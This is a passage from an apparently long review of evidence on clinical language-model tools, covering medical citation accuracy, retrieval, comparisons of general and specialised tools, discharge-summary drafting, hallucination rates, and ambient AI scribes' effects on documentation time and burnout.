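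Models have probably become better at citing medical sources since *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found that between 50% and 90% of responses, depending on the model, were not fully supported by their sources. About 30% of individual statements from GPT-4o with web search had no support. In the newer test, the stronger models rarely gave quotes that supported no part of a claim. The two tests are only loosely comparable, because Zhang and colleagues supplied the guideline sections. But the results suggest that the typical fault in a strong model's citation is now a missing detail, which is harder to notice than an irrelevant paper.

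### What retrieval adds

In the expert evaluation, models given documents often did no better than models without them. With conventional retrieval, the experts rated 62% of GPT-4o's answers as factual, down from 68% without it. When the software failed to fetch a required fact, the models also tended to leave out information they had included when answering without documents.

Stronger models benefited less from retrieval. Kim and colleagues improved on conventional retrieval by rewriting the search and filtering out irrelevant passages, then compared accuracy with and without retrieval on published clinical cases from *JAMA*. Llama-3.1-8B gained 5.0 percentage points with the improved pipeline. GPT-5.4 lost 5.0 points with conventional retrieval and about one point with the improved pipeline. A plausible explanation is that a strong model has already learned most of what is in the textbooks,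 so relevant passages add little and irrelevant ones lead to errors.

The CORA results are more favourable. On older exam questions, retrieval added 0.3 points for GPT-5 and 8.6 for Gemma 3, the weakest of the five models tested. On case reports published after the models' training ended, the gains were 3.4 and 22.7 points respectively. These figures include only questions for which CORA rated its evidence as sufficient, so they do not measure the gain across all questions.

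Retrieval should therefore be most useful for information the model could not have learned in training, such as a guideline revised last month, a hospital's own antibiotic policy or the patient's record. It can also give a clinician sources to check, even when it doesn't improve accuracy. A buyer can ask the vendor to run the same model with and without retrieval on the hospital's own questions, and should repeat the comparison whenever the vendor changes the model or the library.

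### General models or clinical search tools?

Clinicians can ask a general model, such as ChatGPT, or a specialised tool, such as OpenEvidence. UpToDate, a long-established medical reference work, now has an AI version. Two comparisons published in June 2026 reached opposite conclusions about whether general models or specialised tools are better.

Vishwanath and colleagues, most of them at the New York hospital system NYU Langone Health, published theirs in *Nature Medicine*. They used 500 questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam (MedQA), 500 tasks from HealthBench, which scores answers against criteria written by physicians, and 100 questions that NYU physicians had put to the hospital's own version of ChatGPT. Twelve physicians graded the answers to the real questions from 1 to 4 without knowing which system wrote them. Dennstädt, in *Medicine*, gives these scores:

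| System | Exam questions | HealthBench (out of 100) | Real questions (1–4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4% | 79.3 | 3.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.2% | 88.0 | 3.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.2% | 77.0 | 3.52 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6% | 62.6 | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4% | 61.3 | 3.17 |

Google's ordinary AI search summary scored 3.27 on the real questions, about the same as the two clinical tools. UpToDate declined to answer 19% of the questions, compared with 1% to 3% for the general models. The graders found no statistically significant difference in safety. According to TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments*, the researchers described the clinical tools as probably safe for routine use.

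Both companies criticized the study. OpenEvidence argued that general models had already seen the benchmark questions in training, an objection Kucharski discusses in *Benchmark bickering*. It also demanded a retraction and alleged that the NYU team had an undisclosed conflict of interest, because OpenEvidence had refused the team's request for access to its software for an in-house product. Eric Oermann, one of the NYU researchers, replied that they stood by the results and had disclosed their relevant interests, as Spichak reports in *Generalist Versus Specialist* (2026).

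The contamination objection is reasonable for the first two tests, but it does not explain the result on the 100 real questions, which the researchers added after peer reviewers raised the same problem. UpToDate fairly complains that nobody can reproduce that part of the study, since the researchers released only sample questions. OpenEvidence later abandoned its low opinion of MedQA. In September, its Darwin model became the first to score 100% on the test, according to Bruce's *OpenEvidence's new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark* (2026).

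The second comparison is *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026). It used 620 questions that physicians had typed into OpenEvidence, lightly reworded. For each, a physician from the relevant specialty saw two unlabelled answers side by side and chose the better one on accuracy, usefulness, quality of sources, ease of checking and completeness. The 149 graders made 1,156 such comparisons. The main measure was

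win difference = (wins − losses) / comparisons

so a system that won as often as it lost would score zero. On accuracy, OpenEvidence scored +25 percentage points, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about −2, and GPT-5.5 scored −21. OpenEvidence also came first on the other four criteria. Its lead on accuracy fell to about 10 points when only "much better" counted as a win.

OpenEvidence ran the survey and paid the graders, although none of the researchers works for the company and the statistician did not know which system was which. Of the 12,000 physicians invited, 1.2% completed the evaluation. People who like OpenEvidence may have been more likely to take part, but it also won among graders who had no account. The graders' low agreement with one another is a bigger worry. On a scale where 0% is chance and 100% is perfect agreement, they reached between 23% and 38% on four of the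 criteria and 9% on ease of checking. Feng and colleagues call most of these values moderate to high, which overstates the agreement. In the main analysis, the graders judged the quality of sources from the text of the answer alone, without seeing the citations.

In each study, the real questions came from people who had chosen to use the kind of tool that won, ChatGPT for NYU's physicians and OpenEvidence for its own users, so each set may contain questions that suit that tool. The NYU graders also scored each answer separately and are not known to have been matched to questions in their specialty. Both studies measured physicians' opinions of the answers, and neither followed any patients. OpenEvidence has released three new models since then, so a hospital can't safely base a purchase on either ranking. It would learn more by having its own specialists compare current versions on its own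 questions.

Adam Rodman directs AI programmes at the Shapiro Center for Research and Education and had no part in the NYU study. He told Spichak that he looks up drug doses in OpenEvidence and takes tricky cases to a general model. This fits what is known about retrieval, since a dose is a fact that can be checked against a source, while a tricky case depends more on reasoning.

### What physicians do with the citations

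CORA's developers also tested how citations affect readers. They recruited 46 physicians working in dermatology, from 21 countries, and gave each of them 16 multiple-choice questions, for a total of 736 decisions. The physician first answered each question alone, then saw CORA's answer with its cited passages, marked whether each passage supported that answer, and kept or changed her own.

| | Right after seeing CORA's answer | Wrong after seeing CORA's answer |
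|---|---|---|
| Right alone (521) | 498 | 23 |
| Wrong alone (215) | 110 | 105 |

Physicians' accuracy rose from 521 of 736 answers (70.8%) to 608 (82.6%). CORA helped them correct 110 answers, but 23 right answers became wrong. Of the 46 physicians, 37 improved and one got worse.

The citations were mediocre. For questions rated by three physicians, the majority judged 60.6% of individual citations to be supportive. At least one citation supported the answer for 80.2% of these questions. CORA was right 92.9% of the time when it had such a citation and 65.8% when it did not, so a supporting citation was a useful sign that the answer was correct.

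Chanda and colleagues then looked at the decisions in which either the physician or CORA had been right at first, but not both. They used two measures:

reliance on good advice = wrong answers corrected / cases where the physician was wrong and CORA was right

self-reliance = right answers kept / cases where the physician was right and CORA was wrong

An ideal user would score 100% on both. The results varied greatly with whether the physician thought at least one citation supported CORA's answer.

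| | Saw support | Saw no support | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliance on good advice | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) | 110 of 171 (64.3%) |
| Self-reliance | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) | 31 of 48 (64.6%) |

When CORA was wrong, physicians abandoned a correct answer in 15 of the 23 cases where they found its citations convincing, and in 2 of the 25 where they did not.

The physicians had good reason to consider the citations. Among these disagreements, CORA was right in 121 of 144 cases (84%) where the physician thought the citations supported its answer, and in 50 of 75 (67%) where she did not. Trusting the supported answers corrected 93 errors and introduced 15. But the physicians had little way to tell those 15 cases from the rest, because the cited passages were on the right subject and seemed to fit.

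The counts also imply that CORA alone was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5%, a higher share than the physicians got right with its help. This somewhat supports Emanuel and colleagues' argument that human approval can make decisions worse. But these were exam questions that supplied every relevant fact, and they were limited to those for which CORA had judged its evidence sufficient. CORA also gave wrong advice in only 17 of the 23 cases in which a physician changed a right answer to a wrong one. In the other six, CORA had agreed with the right answer and the physician changed it anyway, perhaps by accident.

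The study cannot show that convincing citations caused physicians to give up right answers, because it did not assign the support at random. Each physician rated the citations after seeing CORA's answer, so one who had already decided to switch may have been more likely to call them supportive. The groups were also small, so the true rate of self-reliance with perceived support could plausibly be anywhere from 17% to 53%. No physicians saw CORA's answers without citations, and none answered the questions a second time without CORA, so part of the overall gain may come from thinking again.

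CORA also ran on Llama-4 Scout, although GPT-5 scored higher in the same system. The researchers wanted a model that a hospital could run on its own computers, which is sensible for patient data. A better model would give wrong advice less often, but physicians might find its remaining errors at least as convincing.

### Asking a question and checking the sources

In *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care*, physicians in the United States and the Netherlands said they checked answers against their own knowledge and gut feeling, or challenged the model with more questions. Seeing references gave them a sense of security. The CORA results suggest that this sense of security is partly justified, but not enough for physicians to act on it. *When fluency outpaces provenance* proposes better checks: whether the source exists, whether it supports the particular claim, and whether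 it is adequate for the intended use.

Suppose the physician of the invented 78-year-old wants to know whether her patient should take a lower dose of apixaban. She could work like this:

1. Write down a provisional answer before opening the tool, even if it is only "probably not".
2. Include the facts that could change the answer, here the patient's age, weight, kidney function and reason for taking the drug. Leave out guesses, which can steer the search.
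3. Pick out the part of the reply she would act on. Say the tool answers that "older patients should take 2.5 mg twice daily" and links to the American label.
4. Open the link and find the sentence that covers that part, including the number, the timing and the type of patient. For atrial fibrillation, the label reserves the lower dose for patients who meet at least two of three conditions: age 80 or over, weight of 60 kg or less, and a raised creatinine level in the blood, a sign of poor kidney function. The link is real and the dose is in it, but it does not support the claim. At 78, this patient would need to meet both of the other conditions.
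5. Check that the source is current and applies in her country.
6. Ask separately about interactions and reasons not to give the drug, because checking a citation cannot reveal what the answer left out.
7. If the tool contradicts her provisional answer, confirm the point in a source she finds herself before changing her mind. If she cannot find support, she should treat the claim as having no citation at all and ask a pharmacist.

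## Summarising the record and drafting discharge summaries

A discharge summary, written when a patient leaves hospital, tells her own doctor what happened, which drugs changed and what still needs doing. April Liang, a hospital physician, says in Stanford's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* (2026) that each one takes her 15 to 30 minutes. Sometimes she has met the patient only shortly before discharge. The most informative tests of how well a model summarises a real record concern discharge summaries.

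### From hundreds of notes to one page

A long or complicated hospital stay can produce hundreds of notes, according to *Generating Faithful and Complete Hospital-Course Summaries from the Electronic Health Record* (2024). Software has to select which notes to give the model.

In *Real-World Implementation of Large Language Models for Writing Clinical Discharge Summaries*, Carenzo, Goldsmith and colleagues describe how they prepared the records of 52 stays at a group of five London hospitals for a model to summarise. They first watched junior doctors write summaries to see which documents the doctors opened. Their software then collected every document from the stay and removed formatting and stock phrases. It left out some nursing notes and ward-meeting notes, which four of the doctors had agreed were less useful, and any existing discharge summary, which would have given the model the answer.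 It joined the rest in date order.

The model, GPT-4, could take in 128,000 tokens, or very roughly 95,000 words. If the text for a stay exceeded this limit, the software split it into five overlapping chunks, had the model delete repetition from each without rewording anything, and joined the results. The model then wrote its draft from the text, a template and four sample cases.

Any of these steps can lose a fact, such as a fall in the night that only a nurse recorded. The standard content filter also refused some requests because they contained violent language, until the team changed the filter's settings.

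*Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* (Small, Austrian and colleagues, 2025) tested a tool in Epic's record system that heavily condensed the notes. It skipped notes of 500 characters or fewer and had GPT-3.5 summarise each of the others. GPT-4 merged those summaries into daily ones, then listed what had changed from one day to the next. The final draft came largely from summaries of summaries, and it often got the order of events wrong. Newer models can read more text at once and don't need this workaround.

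Stanford's MedAgentBrief software first writes a draft from the admission note and the latest note. It then works through the notes in date order, revises the draft, checks it and adds citations, according to TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing*.

### One hallucination and one omission

Two fractions show why omissions are harder to notice than hallucinations:

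hallucinated share = statements the record does not support / all statements in the summary

omitted share = important facts missing from the summary / all important facts in the record

A physician can estimate the second only by reading the whole record and deciding what matters in it, which is the work she wanted the model to do.

Suppose the invented 78-year-old from earlier sections spends five days in hospital with pneumonia. Her record, much shortened, looks like this:

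| Entry | What it records |
|---|---|
| Monday, admission note | Pneumonia. Takes apixaban for atrial fibrillation. Start antibiotics by drip. |
| Tuesday, ward round | Black stools overnight. Pause apixaban. Arrange endoscopy. |
| Wednesday, endoscopy report | Stomach ulcer, no longer bleeding. Start omeprazole. Restart apixaban in seven days if blood count is stable. |
| Thursday, chest scan report | Pneumonia clearing. Small nodule in right lung. Repeat scan in three months. |
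| Friday, ward round | Well. Home today. Antibiotic tablets for three more days. |

The model drafts this summary:

> The patient's pneumonia is clearing on antibiotics, with three more days of tablets to take. The patient also had bleeding from a stomach ulcer due to ibuprofen and is now taking omeprazole. Apixaban for atrial fibrillation is on hold and will restart next Wednesday if the blood count is stable.

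The ibuprofen is a hallucination. It is plausible because ibuprofen is a common cause of ulcers, but a search of the record for "ibuprofen" finds nothing. If the draft has citations, that statement probably links to the endoscopy report, which mentions an ulcer but gives no cause.

The draft omits the lung nodule, and opening its citations would not reveal this, so the physician has to start from the record. She should read the conclusion of each scan report and check that the draft covers every recommended follow-up. She should do the same for drugs that anyone started, stopped or changed, and for test results still to come. These lists are far shorter than the notes, so the check is feasible even after a long stay. She should take them from the record system rather than from the model, since a report that never reached the model will also be missing from its list.

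In this case the omission is the much worse error. Someone on apixaban should generally avoid ibuprofen anyway, but the omitted nodule could be an early cancer that nobody follows up.

Hallucinations can be harder to find than this one. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, which used simulated records, a model wrote that the dose of a diabetes drug was increased "due to worsening control". The dose was actually increased because the patient tolerated the starting dose, and nobody had yet repeated the blood test. Searching the record for the drug would have confirmed the increase, so a reader had to open the entry to see that the reason was wrong.

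### Blind comparisons with clinicians' summaries

The London group then published a much larger study in *JAMA Network Open* in 2026. According to Imperial College London, it covered 1,294 real hospital stays. GPT-4o mini, a small model that is now old, drafted summaries from the record for about half of them, and the rest had the summaries that clinicians wrote at the time. Twelve doctors who routinely write discharge summaries judged them without knowing which ones the model had written. They would have approved 92% of the model's drafts with no more than minor changes, compared with 70% of the clinicians' summaries.

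The model's summaries also scored better on potential harm from wrong or missing information. *AI discharge summaries outperform doctors in London trial* (Yesil, 2026) reports that 26.2% of the model's accounts of the stay scored 3 or higher for potential harm, against 45.1% of the clinicians'. In the section on plans and requested actions, the shares were 26.8% for the model and 51.5% for the clinicians.

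The approval and harm results are hard to reconcile. If reviewers rejected about 8% of the model's drafts but gave 26% a harm score of at least 3, they were willing to approve at least 18% despite that score. The "minor change" may have corrected the harmful error. A high approval rate therefore doesn't mean the drafts were safe to send unedited, and Imperial acknowledges that some contained incorrect information.

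The review was retrospective, covering stays from September 2022 to September 2023, which limits what it can show about use on a working ward. No draft went to a patient's doctor, and nobody had to correct one at the end of a shift, whereas the clinicians wrote their summaries on ordinary working days. Reviewers checked both kinds of summary against the record, so a clinician could have lost marks for including something she knew but had not recorded. The median stay was only three days, so the study provides little evidence about long stays, where selecting and cutting the notes matters most.

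Two earlier comparisons favoured the clinicians on some measures. In *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025), 22 senior physicians at the University of California, San Francisco, reviewed the physician's and the model's summaries for 100 stays of three to six days. In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, eight clinicians at a Dutch hospital reviewed 292 pairs. The model's summaries came from a tool in the hospital's record system. Neither group of reviewers knew which summaries a model had written.

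| Hospital | Measure | Model | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCSF | Overall quality (1–5) | 3.67 | 3.77 |
| UCSF | Completeness (1–5) | 3.72 | 4.13 |
| UCSF | Errors per summary | 2.91 | 1.82 |
| UCSF | Potential harm (0–7) | 0.84 | 0.36 |
| Dutch hospital | Both reviewers trusted the summary | 85.3% | 95.5% |

The difference in overall quality at UCSF could be due to chance. The model's summaries were more concise and coherent, and the average harm score was low for both. One of the model's summaries had a harm score of 4 or more, which indicates potential permanent harm, while none of the physicians' did. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Researchers*, the physicians' narratives were just as likely as the model's to contain hallucinations, so the model's additional errors were presumably omissions and inaccuracies. The Dutch reviewers also found the model's summaries less complete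 than the physicians', but about equally correct.

The quality of the clinicians' summaries may partly explain why London's results differed from those of the other two hospitals. London reviewers would have approved 70% of the clinicians' summaries unchanged or with minor changes, while both Dutch reviewers trusted 95.5%. The reviewers were answering different questions, so the percentages aren't directly comparable. Still, a model that wrote equally well everywhere could produce better summaries than the clinicians in one hospital and worse ones in another. To know which result to expect, a hospital should first have someone grade its own summaries.

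### Drafts on a working ward

Stanford tested its drafts in live use from 1 August to 11 October 2025. Each morning, the 11 physicians on a 24-bed unit received an email with a draft for each of their patients, and could ignore the drafts if they wished. The software produced 1,274 drafts over 384 discharges. Physicians used text from the drafts in 57% of the final summaries, according to TechTarget.

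They also gave safety feedback on 100 unedited drafts. They found omissions in 25%, inaccuracies in 20% and hallucinations in 2%, and rated 88% as having no potential for harm. The missing information was often the plan for a stable long-term illness or the doctors' uncertainty about a diagnosis. In other cases the draft mentioned a detail but gave it too little emphasis. Epocrates adds that some omissions concerned events after the overnight draft or information outside the notes. Any draft written the night before discharge will lack decisions made that morning.

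One physician rated a draft as likely to cause moderate harm. The draft correctly stated that a patient had switched from intravenous antibiotics to tablets, but omitted that the nine-day treatment was already complete and that the tablets were to prevent infection because of a different condition. A doctor could reasonably have concluded that the original infection still needed treatment. Two independent reviewers later decided that the draft posed no risk, so physicians who had the whole case disagreed about the harm.

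Nobody reported severe harm in the 100 rated drafts, but the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. The physicians could also report only the omissions they noticed. Stanford describes a draft that alerted Liang to a patient's anaemia, which had little to do with the admission but mattered to the patient's regular doctor. If the draft had left it out, Liang might never have noticed the omission.

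The physicians saved an average of 2.9 minutes per summary, a difference that could be due to chance. Nearly a third of them believed they were saving more than 15 minutes. The researchers think the physicians overestimated because correcting a draft feels like less work than starting from nothing. The average score for work exhaustion fell from 1.75 to 1.20, below the 1.33 that Epocrates gives as the cutoff for burnout. But only ten physicians answered that survey, and exhaustion rose for two of them. Three reported a higher mental load. The researchers warn that the benefit could disappear if managers respond by giving physicians more patients.

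Stanford kept the tool running for another six months, then switched it off in April 2026 in favour of a similar one from its medical records supplier. The pilot's safety ratings don't apply to the replacement, and the researchers plan to develop a way to evaluate vendors' tools.

The Stanford ratings describe drafts before editing. Small and colleagues looked at what remains afterwards, in a simulation at NYU Langone Health. Ten junior doctors had ten minutes to read a patient's record and three minutes to improve a summary, without knowing whether a model or a physician had written it. The main measure was

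share edited = fewest character changes that turn one version into the other / length of the longer version

The doctors edited 31.5% of the text in the model's drafts and 44.8% of the text in the physicians' summaries. Some of that gap reflects length, since the model's drafts were longer and the number of changes did not differ significantly. A low percentage can also mean that the editor trusted the draft too much.

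Eight senior physicians then compared the edited versions in pairs. They found the model's versions more complete but also more prone to false statements. The physician's version was freer of false statements in 26% of the comparisons and the model's in 9.5%. Most of the differences were slight. Small and colleagues call this the first evidence that a model's drafts may lead hurried clinicians to make more documentation errors, and Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’* links the finding to automation bias. The models were GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so newer ones should leave fewer errors to catch, but the three-minute limit is still realistic.

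### What a 12% hallucination rate counts

In September 2026, Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) reported on a study in which Bodanki and colleagues at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital group, evaluated another Epic tool. The study counted individual statements, so the headline figure does not mean that about one summary in eight contained a hallucination.

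Software broke 671 summaries into 40,452 "atomic content units", which CHAI's *Testing and Evaluation (T&E) Framework* defines as verifiable facts that cannot be broken down further. For example, "She has a stomach ulcer and takes omeprazole" contains two units. The software flagged 11.79% of the units as hallucinations, or about seven of the roughly 60 units in an average summary.

A rate per statement can be converted into a rate per summary if errors occur independently. For an error rate p and n statements:

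P(at least one hallucination) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If hallucinations occurred independently, a rate of only 0.5% per statement would mean that 26% of 60-statement summaries had at least one. At 11.79%, nearly all would have one. Real errors cluster, so the true share of summaries affected is probably lower, but it is likely to be far above 12%.

This is why the Mount Sinai figure can't be compared with Stanford's 2%, the share of drafts in which a busy physician reported a hallucination. Kornblith (2025), in *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, also measured the share of summaries with hallucinations, and found them in 42% of those GPT-4 wrote for 100 emergency visits. The reported rate depends on the reviewer's strictness as well as the unit counted, as studies of visit notes show even more clearly.

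The Mount Sinai detector can also be wrong. It agreed with physicians on 96.95% of statements in a check of only five summaries. If it disagreed with them equally often across the whole set, the true hallucination rate could be as low as about 9%, if every disagreement was a false alarm, or as high as about 15%, if every one was a missed hallucination.

Epic's Inpatient Insights drew on an average of 5.8% of the available notes. *AI for Clinicians* describes it as a summary of recent patient data and lists Epic's discharge summary tool separately, so Epic may have intended it to ignore most of the older notes. This becomes dangerous when a clinician takes the summary for the patient's whole history. The tool's inconsistency is harder to excuse. When it produced a summary a second time, the two versions had the same meaning in only 37.9% of 385 pairs. New entries may explain some of the changes,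 but two clinicians looking after the same patient could still be working from different accounts. In a survey, 45.9% of clinicians said they were comfortable relying on the output with little verification.

### Is a clinician's summary the right standard?

Clinicians' own summaries are often poor. *Expert-Rated Documentary Quality of AI-Assisted Hospital Discharge Reports* cites more than fifteen years of research showing that conventional reports are often incomplete, late or without a workable plan for what happens next. In London, reviewers gave about half of the clinicians' plans a harm score of 3 or higher. A hospital that rejects a model because its drafts contain errors may therefore end up with summaries that contain more errors.

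That is a good argument for comparing the model with clinicians when deciding whether to adopt it. But an average score can hide a change in the kind of error. A tired doctor may leave a section nearly empty, and the patient's regular doctor can see the gap and call the ward. She has no reason to call if a well-organised summary looks complete but omits the lung nodule. Two summaries with the same harm score could therefore have different effects, and none of these studies tracked what the receiving doctors did.

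The record can also be wrong. Doctors copy old passages forward without editing them, as Small and colleagues point out, so a model can faithfully repeat an outdated drug list. A reviewer who checks the summary only against the notes will miss the error. Someone has to check at least the drug list with the patient.

Every discharge summary should state which drugs changed and why, which results are outstanding, and who must do what by when. For these facts, it is not enough for a model to do better than the average clinician. A hospital can check these items in every discharge, whether a model or a clinician wrote the first draft.

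The most useful study would compare clinicians who have a model's draft with clinicians who don't, on the same wards and with the same time to finish. The London reviewers judged unedited drafts, and the NYU experiment was a simulation. A hospital could randomly assign discharges to either method, then count the follow-up scans that never took place and the drug errors that patients' own doctors found.

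## Writing visit notes from a recording

A visit note is easier to check than a discharge summary, because the physician can compare an ambient scribe's draft with her fresh memory of the visit. Scribes appeal to clinicians because writing notes takes up part of their evenings. *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* cites a survey of nearly 1,400 emergency physicians in which 31% reported spending more than six hours a week on records after hours.

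### From consent to signature

Clinicians first ask the patient for permission to record. In a trial at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), physicians had to tell patients about the recording and get their verbal consent, according to BiotechHunter's *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribe Technologies*. Fewer than 10% of patients declined, UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time* reports. Afshar and Baumann (2026), in *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence*, report a far lower figure at the University of Wisconsin, where 22 patients (0.08%) declined. Differences in how clinicians asked for consent and recorded refusals may explain some of the gap.

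The clinician then starts an app, often on her phone, and sees the patient as usual. Speech-recognition software turns the recording into a transcript that labels who said what. *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients* describes Note Buddy, a scribe that Singapore General Hospital built for itself. Note Buddy can take in about 96,000 words and identifies the speaker and language of each word, so it can handle conversations that mix English, Mandarin and Malay.

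A model summarizes the transcript under the usual headings, such as the patient's account, the examination, the clinician's assessment and the plan. The clinician edits and signs this draft before it is added to the patient's record.

Errors can enter at both software steps. Speech recognition may transcribe a drug's name incorrectly, and the model may then write a fluent sentence about the wrong drug. A scribe that works from sound also misses anything nobody said, so a physician who presses on a patient's abdomen has to state her findings aloud or type them in afterwards.

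### How much time clinicians save

*Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) reports a two-month trial in which Paul Lukac and colleagues at UCLA randomly assigned 238 outpatient physicians from 14 specialties to three groups. One group got a scribe called Nabla, another got Microsoft's DAX Copilot, and the third carried on as before.

Physicians with Nabla cut their average time per note from 4 minutes 30 seconds to 3 minutes 49 seconds. But the control group, which had no scribe, also got faster, from 4 minutes 22 seconds to 4 minutes 4 seconds. The Nabla group's time therefore fell by 23 seconds more per note, and the trial's adjusted estimate is a 9.5% reduction. The estimate for DAX was 1.7%, which could easily be chance.

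Physicians used the scribes in only about 30% of visits, so the average time saving also counts notes written without one. If all of Nabla's saving came from the visits where it was used, it saved about 78 seconds per note it drafted. Physicians probably chose the visits where they expected it to help, so using it for every visit might save less per note.

The Wisconsin trial randomly assigned 66 practitioners to start using a scribe called Abridge in week 1, 7 or 13, and compared those using it with those still waiting. Time on notes fell by about 22 minutes a day, according to Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial*. Work outside scheduled hours fell by half an hour a day, but this result was no longer statistically significant once the researchers removed the most extreme 3% of observations.

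The largest of these studies appeared in *JAMA* in April 2026. Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, in *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity*, followed 8,581 clinicians at five American academic health systems, of whom 1,809 received access to a scribe. They did not assign the scribes at random, so they compared changes over time:

effect = (change among scribe users) − (change among other clinicians)

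Before adjustment, scribe users' documentation time fell from 2.68 to 2.57 hours per eight hours of scheduled patient care, while the other clinicians' rose from 2.55 to 2.66. The two changes differ by about 13 minutes, or 16 minutes after adjustment, which is roughly 10% of documentation time. Work outside scheduled hours did not change significantly.

Scribe users also had about half a visit more per week than expected, worth $167 a month in billing. In the unadjusted figures, weekly visits fell in both groups, by 1.47 among scribe users and 1.83 among the others. The extra half visit therefore reflects a smaller decline, which gives managers no reason to expect their clinic to see more patients than before.

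Clinicians who used the scribe in at least half their visits saved 27 minutes of documentation and saw one more patient a week, but only 32% of users used it that often, according to Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use*. At four of the five sites, clinicians chose whether to have a scribe. Rotenstein and colleagues' method removes stable differences between users and non-users, but not the effects of other changes made when a clinician starts using the scribe, such as reorganising the working day.

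Simulations show much bigger time savings. *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation* reports a 69.1% reduction in documentation time in staged primary-care visits. In practice, clinicians leave the scribe off for many visits, and they already have shortcuts. Before the Wisconsin trial, 56 of its 66 practitioners used templates. In Singapore, Tan (2026) had observers time 169 consultations instead of relying on computer logs. Documentation time fell from 5.3 to 4.5 minutes, but visits did not get significantly shorter.

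Notes written faster with an AI scribe may also be longer. Wong (2026), in *AI scribe use associated with reduced documentation time but longer clinical notes*, summarises a study that found both. Longer notes take more time for everyone who later reads them.

### Why burnout may fall more than note time

Burnout is exhaustion and detachment caused by work, and researchers measure it with questionnaires. The UCLA results for the two scribes, each compared with the control group, suggest that time spent on notes only partly explains burnout.

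| Change compared with control | Nabla | DAX Copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Time per note | −9.5% | −1.7% |
| Work exhaustion (0–4) | −0.23 | −0.32 |
| Task load (0–400) | −31.7 | −39.9 |
| Work environment and burnout score (10–50, higher is better) | +2.7 | +2.8 |

DAX users saved no measurable time but reported at least as much relief as Nabla users. Rebecca Mishuris, senior author of the *JAMA* study, also thinks the time savings are too small to fully explain the drop in burnout that earlier studies reported.

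One plausible explanation is that scribes make the visit less tiring, because the physician no longer has to listen, type and remember at once. In Singapore, clinicians' eye contact with the patient rose from 69.6% to 77.1% of the consultation. Ten Wisconsin participants interviewed after the trial described paying more attention to patients and feeling less mental strain. One DAX user quoted in *Clinician Experiences With Ambient Scribe Technology to Assist With Documentation Burden* found it "far less time-saving than I had anticipated", while another valued talking without looking at the screen.

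The other explanation is expectation. Physicians inevitably know whether they have a scribe. Those who have just received one may feel hopeful, and those in the control group may feel overlooked. Both feelings would affect questionnaire answers more than computer-recorded time. The UCLA trial lasted only two months, too short to tell whether the relief persists.

### Why before-and-after surveys look better

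*Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* (2025) surveyed volunteers at six American health systems before they got an AI scribe and again after 30 days. The share with burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8%. The study had no control group, so it can't show how much of the drop would have happened anyway. People often volunteer for help when work is at its worst, and some would have felt better a month later without it.

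Without the control group at UCLA, Nabla would appear to have cut note time by 15%, because a before-and-after comparison would also credit it with time physicians saved by getting faster in general.

Dropouts can exaggerate the benefit too. Of the 451 clinicians who enrolled in the six-system survey, 272 completed both questionnaires, and those who disliked the scribe may have been less likely to answer the second. If burnout had not changed among those who dropped out, it would have fallen by about 8 percentage points across everyone enrolled, instead of 13.

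The apparent size of the effect also depends on the measure. In Wisconsin, the average score for exhaustion and disengagement started at 2.49 on a five-point scale, just above the cutoff of 2.33 for high exhaustion. The scribe lowered it by 0.44 points. Many practitioners were near the cutoff, so the share above it fell from 56.1% to 35.4%, as large a drop as before-and-after surveys report. Those percentages match 37 of 66 people at the start and 23 of 65 later, so they appear to be a before-and-after count within the trial. Rethinking Clinical Trials' *Grand Rounds January 30, 2026* (2026) describes the result as a 20% reduction in burnout.

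In August, Gong, Bang and Lee (2026) reviewed this evidence in *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*. They rated the UCLA trial at low risk of bias, had some concerns about Wisconsin's, and judged most before-and-after studies of scribes to be at serious risk. They have low certainty that scribes reduce burnout, partly because the studies relied on early volunteers and a few products. They found that no study used a validated measure of the strain of checking drafts.

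*Comparing ambient scribes* (Chowdhury, Casey and colleagues, 2026) randomised 160 clinicians at Duke to use two scribe products in different orders. Burnout fell with both products, and work outside scheduled hours barely changed. The trial is good evidence about which product clinicians preferred, but it can't show whether the scribes caused the fall in burnout, because it had no comparison group without a scribe.

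### An audit of three scribes

UCLA's physicians reported that drafts "occasionally" contained clinically significant inaccuracies, most often omissions or wrong pronouns, and the trial recorded one mild safety event. Those reports include only the errors that busy physicians noticed. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, searched more systematically by running the same 142 consultations through three commercial scribes and checking the 565 resulting notes.

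British clinicians saw actors in 57 of the consultations, 45 were simulated American visits, and Fox and colleagues wrote the other 40, so none was live care. Two products worked from audio, and the third worked from transcripts and produced notes in two formats. None of the three had access to a patient record.

Models did most of the checking:

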